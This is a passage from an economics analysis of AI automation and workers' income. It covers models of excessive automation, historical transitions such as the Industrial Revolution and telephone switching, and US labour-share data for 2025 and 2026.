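The elasticity of capital is the assumption with the largest effect. Zwick says most economists think capital responds to taxes more than labour does, and cites estimates of 6 to 14. Robert Hall, another discussant, argued that if the response were unlimited, the best capital tax would be around 10%, which is what the United States had in the 2010s. An elasticity of 2 gives a similar answer in the formula above if *m* stays the same. Acemoglu replied that a single firm can easily attract more capital, but that households as a whole do not increase their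 saving by nearly as much when taxes fall. His evidence comes largely from changes to wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia, and how well it applies to the United States is uncertain. The tax system still appears biased against labour at an elasticity of 1, but not at every value that serious economists defend.

Studies of what happened after the deductions became more generous don't settle the matter. Zwick cites research in which local employment held steady or rose. But the model of Acemoglu and colleagues also predicts a small rise, and they object that payroll tax cuts would have produced a larger one. One of the studies Zwick cites found that firms that bought more equipment because of the deductions employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, as one would expect if some of the equipment replaced people.

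### Lost customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a firm that replaces its workers also takes away some of its rivals' customers. This distortion could exist even under an ideal tax code.

Suppose *N* identical firms sell in the same market. A task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does, so a firm that automates it saves *s* = $70. The worker makes up 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 poorer. She spends half of her income on what these firms sell, so together they lose *ℓ* = $35 in sales. The firm that automated keeps the whole $70 saving but loses only $35/*N* in sales, because the loss is spread evenly across all the firms.

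Firms also have to fit AI into their operations, and this gets harder as they move on to less suitable tasks. Let the cost rise steadily from nothing for the first task to *k* = $100 for the last. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *kα*. It continues until that cost uses up its own gain:

*kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of the lost sales:

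*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k* = (70 − 35) / 100 = 35%

With very many competitors, *ℓ*/*N* is close to zero and each automates 70% of its tasks. The amounts in the table are averages over all tasks, automated or not, and workers' income includes any income displaced workers recover.

| Firms in the market | Tasks automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' income per task | Corrective tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
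| One, or all acting together | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 | none |
| Two | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 | $17.50 |
| Seven | 65% | $1.63 | $54.50 | $30 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51 | $35 |

In the bottom row, owners earn no more than they would with no automation, and workers have lost almost half their income. Both groups would be better off if firms automated less. But each firm's best choice is to automate 70% whatever the others do, so a promise to automate less would not last.

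A tax of *τ* on each automated task changes the firm's calculation to *kα* = *s* − *τ* − *ℓ*/*N*. For the firm to stop where all of them together would want it to, the right-hand side has to equal *s* − *ℓ*, which requires

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

This is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. With seven firms it is $30 per task, or six-sevenths of $35.

Falk and Tsoukalas show that several better-known policies would not have the same effect. A tax on profits takes the same percentage however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable. A universal basic income gives every firm more sales whether or not it automates. Sharing profits with workers helps somewhat, since they spend part of the money in the same market. But even if seven firms had to hand over all their profits, they would still automate 61% of tasks.

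Better jobs for displaced workers would shrink the problem directly by reducing *ℓ*. If these workers earned more than before, *ℓ* would be negative and competing firms would automate too little. For example, if the new jobs paid 20% more than the old ones, firms acting together would automate 80% of tasks, while a very large number of competing firms would still automate only 70%. Falk and Tsoukalas consider higher pay unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

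### Does the spending disappear?

Of the $100 that the worker no longer receives, the AI supplier gets $30 and the firm keeps $70, part of which pays for fitting the AI into its operations. In the basic model, the people who receive this money spend none of it on what the sector sells. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend some of their profits there, and find that this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If owners spent half their profits this way, seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%.

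This model covers only one sector. Falk and Tsoukalas think that makes their result cautious, since workers who lose their jobs cut their spending everywhere. But the people who gain also spend everywhere. If they spent every dollar that workers lost, sales would move from one industry to another and total spending would not fall. The loss to the whole economy depends on how much more of each dollar the gainers save than workers do. Suppose workers spend 95 cents of an extra dollar and the gainers spend 70 cents. Moving $70 from workers to the gainers then reduces spending by $17.50, half the loss in the example.

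The model also measures everything in money. The sector produces the same quantity whether people or machines do the work, and when customers have less to spend, prices fall until everything is sold. The $35 that firms lose is therefore $35 that customers save on the same goods. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related omission, which is that their measure leaves out the gains from cheaper goods when AI produces more than the worker did. So 35% is the amount of automation that would suit a cartel, which would also want to keep prices up, but not necessarily the amount that would maximise society's real income.

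Their example still involves real waste, but it comes from the labour market. Firms spend $30 on AI, plus the cost of integrating it, to free a worker whose next job produces at most $30. Unless she values the free time, society gains nothing. If she could move to a job that produced $80, replacing her would be well worth the $30.

Finally, a government or central bank could replace the lost spending. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income. Start with output of 100, of which workers receive 60. Automation then raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%, and raises what the economy could produce at full employment by 10% in the long run. The outcome depends on the central bank:

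| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After, real interest rate held constant | 93 | 53 | 40 |
| After, full employment maintained | 110 | 63 | 47 |

If the central bank does nothing, output falls even though the economy could produce more than before, and workers bear the whole loss. If it adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, workers' incomes fall at first, but they eventually gain too.

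Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to this remedy. Automation can reduce the demand for labour, so full employment may require lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank may have to tolerate inflation. Later, weak spending may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which would both hold down firms' costs and support workers' incomes. They say policy may decide whether there is a slump, but they do not predict one.

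The lost-customer argument is therefore strongest where interest rates are already near zero or governments fail to act. Elsewhere, supporting demand and helping people into new jobs would deal with most of the problem without discouraging automation that really saves resources. There is also little sign of the trap so far. Falk and Tsoukalas say it would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but American profits have grown much faster than wages since 2019.

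### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), start from the fact that displaced workers need time to move into new work and often cannot borrow in the meantime. Suppose that automating a task now instead of later costs a worker $100 this year, while she retrains, and brings her $110 next year. If she can borrow at 5%, she comes out ahead. If she has no savings and nobody will lend to her, she may have to miss rent payments, and would be better off if the firm had waited. The firm can borrow at 5%, and her inability to borrow does not appear in its accounts.

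Beraja and Zorzi conclude that even a government that does not care about inequality should slow automation while workers are changing jobs. Their argument supports a delay, not a permanent restriction. It also assumes that the government cannot support these workers directly with loans or generous unemployment insurance. Where such help reaches people quickly, there is less reason to slow automation.

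### Automating the best-paid jobs

Some employers pay more than workers could earn elsewhere, because a union bargained for it or because they want people to work hard and stay. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in such a job and could earn $20 in another, and a machine can do her work for $25 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but society loses $5 an hour because it spends $25 on a machine to free labour worth $20. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this incentive would lead to excessive automation even with no tax distortions.

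In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo use American data from 1980 to 2016 to estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers. They attribute about a fifth of that effect to the loss of wage premiums. They also calculate that the waste from firms aiming automation at jobs with high premiums cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains.

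If that is right, this distortion is much larger than the one from taxes. But the result depends on identifying how much of a high wage is a premium. Some of the apparent premium may be pay for skills missing from the data, or for dangerous and unpleasant work. Replacing those workers would waste less than the estimate implies, and possibly nothing.

### Steering research

These incentives also affect what inventors work on. If firms will pay more for software that replaces a claims assessor than for software that makes her better at her job, developers will concentrate on the first. The MIT Stone Center argues that the bias in the tax code crowds out "pro-worker" technology this way. Acemoglu and colleagues add that correcting taxes may not be enough, because inventors receive only part of the benefit their work creates and tend to build on what already exists. An economy that has long developed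 automation may therefore keep developing too much of it. They compare this to climate policy, where governments may need to subsidize clean technology as well as tax carbon.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government that wants to help workers should encourage technologies that make labour more useful, raise demand for lower-paid workers, or expand industries in which wages make up much of the cost. A government could apply these tests when deciding which research to fund and what to tax or subsidise.

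It is hard to predict what an invention will do. Lawrence Katz, another discussant of the tax study, gives the example of self-driving long-distance lorries, which might put many drivers out of work for a small saving. They might also lead to new kinds of roads and much cheaper transport, which could create new markets and more jobs in local delivery. General-purpose AI is even harder to classify, because one firm can use a model to assist its programmers while another uses the same model to replace them.

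Steering also matters most when redistribution is costly or ineffective, since a government that can easily compensate the losers has less reason to interfere with what people invent. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the value of steering rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but falls past a certain point. They conclude that governments should then rely more on redistribution, because making workers slightly more productive achieves little when there is little they can do better than machines.

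## What happened to workers in earlier technological transitions?

In theory, the effect of automation on wages depends on how quickly investors supply new machines and how much new work appears for people. Both have varied widely over the past 250 years. During the British Industrial Revolution, wages lagged behind output for decades before catching up. In American industry, wages mostly kept pace with output from the arrival of electric power until the 1970s. Since about 1980, as computers and robots have spread, many American workers' pay has fallen behind output.

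### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers' living standards stood still. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that Engels was roughly right about the decades before he wrote. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but the real wage rose by only 12%. In the worst period, 1800 to 1830, real wages did not grow at all. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. By Allen's estimates, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, and did not recover until around 1900. Capital's share doubled, from about 20% to over 40%.

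Historians have long argued about the wage figures. Allen relies on Charles Feinstein's earnings series for manual workers, while Gregory Clark uses a different price index and finds much faster growth. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that real earnings rose between 1780 and 1840 by 46.5% according to Clark, by 35% according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and by 12% to 18% on Feinstein's earnings, depending on the price index. Crafts also corrects the growth of output per worker from 46% to 39%, so on Clark's figures real earnings grew slightly faster than output per worker. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that real wages stall for a time even in Clark's series. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the newer wage series to Feinstein's.

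He does reject Allen's conclusion about the labour share. That share depends on how wages compare with the prices of what Britain produced, not with the cost of living. Machines made cotton cloth much cheaper, but Britain exported much of it, and workers spent most of their money on other things, above all food. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by only 27.1% relative to the cost of living, but by 39.8% relative to the prices of British output, nearly as much as output per worker (43.9%).

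The two accounts start from the same point in 1800 and then diverge:

| Share of British income | 1800, both | 1840, Allen | 1840, Crafts | 1860, Allen | 1860, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 55.8% | 49.0% | 59.2% | 44.4% | 60.2% |
| Land | 18.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Capital | 25.9% | 38.5% | 28.3% | 47.1% | 31.3% |

Most of the difference in 1840 comes from the price index. If Crafts had adjusted wages for the cost of living instead, his method would have given a labour share of about 51%, close to Allen's 49%.

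Crafts has the better argument. A labour share is one sum of money divided by another, so the price of bread should not affect it. Allen's later work, which uses tables from the period showing the number of families in each class and their earnings, gives a labour share of 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. He had earlier found a fall from 50% to 45% between 1801 and 1841, using older data that needed no adjustment for prices. Capital's share rose, mostly at the expense of landowners. Foreign customers gained too, because a given amount of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

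The evidence that living standards lagged is stronger than the evidence that the labour share fell. By Crafts's figures, the lag was widest around 1830 and 1840 and had nearly closed by 1850. Someone who started work in 1800 would have spent most of their working life before it closed.

Men's wages, which dominate the surviving records, are also an incomplete guide to how families lived. Hand spinning had been mainly women's work, and machines destroyed most of it within a few decades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) cites research by Humphries showing that child labour surged among children born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. A family's income could therefore rise because its children had gone to work. Wages also leave out the conditions in fast-growing towns, such as parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

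### The handloom weavers

The mechanization of spinning at first made weavers prosperous. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300 hours. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. People could learn weaving easily and do it at home, so the number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, by the figures Crafts cites. Their average weekly wage peaked at 23 shillings in 1805, then fell to about 8 shillings by 1820 and about 6 by 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

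Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) links the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom, a weaving machine that factories ran on water or steam. The dates only partly support this, because most of the fall came before 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms and its factories employed only 11,000 weavers. The number of handloom weavers was still rising as their pay fell, so overcrowding in the trade probably caused much of the early decline, along with the disruption of the Napoleonic Wars. The power loom then prevented pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s one boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

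Weavers were slow to leave the trade, partly because they valued their independence. At home they could choose their hours and work beside their families, and many saw the factory as a kind of workhouse. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that weavers also had few other jobs to go to. Machines had already taken over spinning, factories preferred women and children, whom they could pay less, and no other local industry was growing fast enough to absorb so many people.

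Parliament gave the weavers little help. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to set a minimum wage for cotton weavers, and in the 1830s it rejected proposals for local boards to fix their piece rates. Until 1824 the law also banned workers from bargaining together. Employers in some areas agreed not to hire workers who had left another mill, and the government did nothing to stop them. In August 1819 troops killed demonstrators while breaking up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester, an event that became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

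A minimum wage might have helped handloom weavers in 1808. Power looms were still rare and hardly faster than handlooms, so employers could not easily have replaced weavers who cost more. A higher wage would have kept some newcomers out of the trade, but it would have protected the people already in it. By the 1830s, a wage that could support a family would probably have sped up the switch to power looms, and weavers needed other work or compensation more than a higher piece rate.

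The weavers' troubles may have changed economic theory. The economist David Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book accepting that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think that what he learned about the weavers as a member of Parliament changed his mind, although the evidence is circumstantial.

### Why wages recovered

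Allen attributes the eventual rise in wages to the accumulation of capital. New technology made each worker more productive, but Britain needed more machines, housing and infrastructure to use it. Capital was therefore scarce, and the return on it rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landowners about a seventh of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose in line with output.

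This resembles the difference between fixed and freely supplied capital in the task model, except that the short run lasted about half a century. It also depends on capital being a poor substitute for labour, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2.

Population growth made the shortage of capital worse, because each additional worker needed equipment and a home. When Allen removes population growth from his model, the pause in wage growth disappears. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause.

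If Crafts is right about the labour share, the shift from labour to capital that Allen's model explains hardly took place. Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, when more efficient engines were driving factories, trains and ships. Population growth had also roughly tripled. He calculates that under the conditions of earlier centuries, this would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result. On this view, the recovery came when the technology matured.

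New industries also created new work. Acemoglu and Johnson point to railways and heavy industry, and to jobs in design, repair, maintenance and offices. They date the widespread growth of such work to after 1850, but some came earlier. Crafts cites figures showing that the lower middle class, which included many of the new occupations, grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks were not enough, and that workers shared in the gains because they won the vote and the right to bargain. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and that year's reform still excluded nearly all workers. Many urban working men first got the vote in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871, but by then real wages had been rising for about thirty years. Votes and unions therefore cannot have started the recovery, though they may have strengthened it.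 Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%, but unions cannot explain all of that difference because cheap American grain was also lowering food prices.

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and created a small inspectorate. The 1847 act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, and since the mills could hardly run without them, many men's hours fell too. These laws clearly reduced child labour and overwork. Their effect on wages is much harder to isolate, and modern reforms provide better evidence on what shorter hours do to pay. For decades the acts covered little besides textiles, so they could not have raised wages across the economy.

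### Electricity and mass production

Electric power took decades to change American factories. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900 and about half by 1920. Steam-powered factories were built around a central engine that turned long shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the whole plant. Manufacturing productivity grew very quickly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

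Mass production replaced much skilled work. After Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, the time to assemble a car's chassis fell from about twelve hours to an hour and a half. This productivity gain, far larger than those from so-so automation, made cars much cheaper, and sales soared, creating work in factories, garages and road building. Many workers hated the line and left, so in 1914 Ford roughly doubled the pay of eligible workers to $5 a day to keep them.

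After 1945 wages grew with productivity for a generation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, calculates that output per hour and the hourly pay of typical American workers both rose by more than 90% between 1948 and 1973. The labour share changed little. American wages did not lag as British wages had. The Depression had left about a quarter of American workers unemployed in 1933, but mainly because demand had collapsed.

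One explanation is that technology kept creating work that ordinary people could do. Autor, Chin and colleagues find in *New Frontiers* (2024) that between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared mostly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations. Schools prepared people for this work, and the share of young Americans who finished high school rose from under 10% in 1910 to about half by 1940.

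Institutions changed as well. Union membership grew from about a tenth of American workers in the early 1930s to about a third after the war, and Congress set a national minimum wage in 1938. Some employers tied pay to productivity by contract, as General Motors did in 1948 when it agreed with the United Auto Workers on yearly raises for both the cost of living and expected gains in productivity. But competition for workers would also have raised pay as productivity grew, and non-union employers raised wages too. The American averages cannot show how much each of these contributed to wage growth.

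### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the American telephone network, and callers began to dial numbers themselves.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) use differences in when cities switched to dial telephone service. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They took the dates from newspapers and company archives, and people's occupations from census records.

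Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Women's name changes at marriage usually make this difficult, so they linked the records using family trees from a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

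Ten years later, the women whose cities had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely than comparable operators elsewhere to be telephone operators, a reduction of about a third. Women over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. For younger women, the effect on employment was smaller and less certain, partly because many would have left work to marry anyway. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, those whose cities had switched worked in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paid occupation.

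In a smaller survey from the time, the US Women's Bureau questioned 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found other work, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

The women who came after them fared very differently. When a city switched, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%, which removed about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Because operators rarely stayed long, the lost jobs might have been the first jobs of 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups. Yet employment among later groups of young women did not fall. More of them took jobs as typists and secretaries, which paid about the same, or in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that their wages fell overall, though pay data from the period are limited.

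The productivity effect cannot explain this recovery, because the new switches saved too little money. Instead, employers seem to have found new kinds of work for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand, so it was not automatic.

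The study is good evidence that a local economy can replace a large number of lost jobs within a decade. But it covers only one occupation, and a comparison between cities cannot detect effects that spread across the country. The change was also gradual at the national level. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its network. If software displaced secretaries, waitresses and operators at the same time, young women would have fewer other jobs to move into.

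### Computers and robots since 1980

Since about 1980 American workers have shared less evenly in the gains. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that between 1979 and 2020 productivity rose by about 60%, while the hourly pay of typical workers rose by less than 20%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of price index, and part from faster growth in pay at the top. But labour's share of income also fell, by seven percentage points between 1980 and 2017.

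In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo measure how much automation contributed to unequal pay. They divide American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US, and estimate how many of each group's tasks machines took over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate is high for groups in which many members did routine work in 1980 in industries that later automated quickly, such as car manufacturing. Wages in groups that lost more tasks fell relative to those of other groups, and the loss of tasks accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the real wages of men without a high school diploma by 8.8%.

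The 50% to 70% estimate covers differences in pay between groups, not how much income moved from wages to profits or inequality within a group, such as the gap between two male graduates of the same age. It also depends on identifying automation correctly. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation partly from falling labour shares within industries, which imports or market power can also cause. They adjust for these and still find a large effect. Their later estimate of 52%, from the study of wage premiums, is near the lower end of the range.

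Research on industrial robots is more mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that between 1990 and 2007 each additional robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who studied 17 countries, find that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues find that in Germany new service jobs made up for those lost in manufacturing.

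New occupations continued to appear. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and his co-authors compared the job titles that the US Census Bureau has used since 1940 and matched them with patents for inventions that replace or assist workers. The paper shows that most Americans now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine maintenance or mental-health counselling. But after 1980, new work appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Factory workers without degrees could rarely enter the professions, and service jobs often paid less than factory work.

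Automation also began to outpace new work. In their 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the two roughly balanced in the four decades after the Second World War. Between 1987 and 2016, according to Robohub's report of their later work, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 16%, while new tasks raised it by 10%. *New Frontiers* also finds that inventions that replace workers have reduced the demand for labour more in the past forty years than before, while inventions that assist workers have not raised it any more than before.

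A long list of new job titles is weak evidence that automation does no lasting harm. It shows that new kinds of work appeared, but not that displaced workers got those jobs or that the jobs paid as well as the old ones.

### Other explanations for the falling labour share

Economists disagree about how much technology contributed to the decline in the labour share before AI. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that cheaper computers and machinery led firms to replace labour with capital, and that this explained about half of the global decline. Their explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, which most other estimates contradict.

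Trade may also have lowered the labour share. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that the labour share fell most in American industries that faced the largest increase in imports. They calculate that imports could account for 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in the payroll share of income over about 25 years. If American firms moved their most labour-intensive work abroad, a smaller share of the income from their remaining work would go to wages. On a simple version of this account, the labour share should have risen in the countries that received the work, but it also fell in China.

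David Autor and another group of colleagues find that the growth of very large firms accounts for much of the decline in America's labour share. Suppose small shops pay 70% of their income to workers and a big chain pays 50%. If the chain's share of the industry's income grows from 30% to 60%, the industry's labour share falls from 64% to 58%, although no firm has changed how it divides its income. Technology may still be behind this shift, since a large firm can spread the cost of expensive software over many more sales.

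Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue that workers lost bargaining power. About a third of private-sector employees belonged to unions in the 1950s, and about 6% do now. Weaker unions would help explain why profits rose while wages stayed low, even when unemployment was low. Unions may have shrunk partly because automation and imports removed jobs in the industries where unions were strongest.

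Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that, after depreciation, the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich economies came almost entirely from housing. That is a good reason to doubt that machines explain the rise in capital income as a whole. Housing explains much less of the fall in the headline American series for labor's share, which leaves out owner-occupied housing.

Some of the decline may also be an accounting effect, even apart from the problems with self-employment and relabelled salaries. Statisticians once treated spending on research and software as a running cost and now treat it as investment, which adds to measured profits. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng calculate that this change can explain the whole long-run decline in the American labour share. They assume that all the extra income belongs to capital, though some of it may reach researchers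 and programmers through pay such as stock options.

These shares add up to far more than 100%, as Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield pointed out in a 2022 review. The studies cover different periods and define the labour share differently, and several of the causes affect one another. The evidence that automation widened pay gaps between groups of workers is stronger than the evidence that it caused most of the fall in labour's share of income.

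### What the record can show

Over the long run, workers gained a great deal from machines that replaced labour. Even on Allen's pessimistic figures, the British real wage was two and a half times as high in 1900 as in 1780. But improvement took anywhere from a few years, for young women in cities that automated their telephone exchanges, to about half a century, for British workers as a whole, and many handloom weavers died before they benefited.

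It is much harder to say why workers did better in some transitions than in others. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that societies can choose technologies that create work for people. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which they help direct, concludes from their research that workers will also need political and bargaining power to share in the gains from AI. That is plausible, but the effects of technology and worker power are hard to separate in the historical record. In Britain, new industries, unions and the vote all spread within a few decades of one another. In the United States, unions grew as mass production spread and shrank as computers spread. No country went through the same technological change twice with different institutions. The telephone study compares places that had automated with places that had not yet done so, but it tests the effect of a machine, not of a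 policy.

The historical record partly supports both sides of the argument over whether market forces will correct the effects of AI. New work and new capital eventually raised wages after the Industrial Revolution, before most workers could vote. But people could still do most paid tasks better or more cheaply than machines then, which would no longer be true under full automation.

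## Who is receiving the gains from AI so far?

Income in the United States has been shifting from workers to owners unusually fast since mid-2025, but the evidence that AI is the cause is much weaker.

### The American figures

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the headline labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, when output per hour was 2.2% higher than a year earlier and real hourly pay was 0.1% lower. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% over the same year.

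The trend continued in the third quarter. Wages and benefits came to 49.6% of all American income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%. Since prices were rising, the headline labour share must have fallen again, probably to about 52.5%.

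| | Headline labour share, nonfarm business | Pay and benefits, whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 62.4% (average) | 58% (in 1980) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 52.5% (estimate) | 49.6% |

The labor share fell by 6.6 percentage points from 1980 to 2025 and by another 1.8 points over the following year. These figures come from different releases, so revisions may account for some of the latest drop. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* reports that raising the share from its late-2025 level to its 1980 level would have given each employed American an average of $12,000 more a year.

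Profits rose as the pay share fell. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that annual corporate profits grew from $3.59 trillion to $4.42 trillion in the year to the third quarter, while the economy grew from $31.18 trillion to $33.06 trillion. The increase in profits therefore equaled 44% of the economy's growth in money terms. Faster replacement of chips and servers cannot explain this, because the official measure of profits already subtracts depreciation.

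### Why the record low is weak evidence about AI

The labour share was falling long before firms used generative AI. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that it stood at 63.9% at the start of 2000, and most of the decline since then came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Older explanations include trade, the growth of very large firms and weaker unions.

Productivity shows no clear break either. American output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947, though faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says most of the productivity gains behind today's profits came before the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, attributes these gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring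 after the pandemic. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter on Daco's measure, which is broader than the one above.

Other economists point to the pandemic. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan finds that the return on capital has been higher since the pandemic than before it, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the recent fall in the labour share is similar to the pattern after earlier recessions. One of them, Richard Audoly, said in an interview for *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) that the share seemed to be falling "across all industries". If AI were the main cause, the fall should be much steeper in software, finance and publishing than in restaurants. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics attributes high profits to dominant companies, weak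 unions, tariffs, and lower corporate taxes and interest rates, and does not mention AI.

James Knightley of the bank ING, however, told Scheid that AI had raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring. That could be true of particular firms without showing up in national averages.

To show that AI is moving income to capital, researchers would need to compare firms or industries that adopted it with similar ones that did not. If, for example, the labour share fell from 60% to 55% at insurers that automated their claims work, but from 60% to 58% at other insurers, AI could explain three of the five points. The case would be stronger if the gap opened only after adoption, remained after subtracting depreciation, and lasted after temporary influences such as the oil-driven inflation of 2026 had passed. Economists would also expect pay or employment to weaken in the occupations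 whose tasks AI can do, and this is the evidence they have looked hardest for.

### What the sceptics say about the trend

Some sceptics deny that there has been a shift. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that labour's share "measured properly" has fluctuated around 70% for almost a century. That is roughly employees' share after depreciation and taxes, which has fallen by nearly seven points since the 1970s, according to DiSalvo and York. Michel also points out that real wages have risen by more than 40% since the 1990s, but real wages can rise while labour's share falls.

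Long (2026) makes a more careful case that money not paid in wages need not go to shareholders. Long wrote the paper, *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technology. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, while dividends and interest grew by only 52%. Taxes on production and imports, which include tariffs, grew by 87%, and rental income, much of it the imputed rent of homeowners, grew by 92%.

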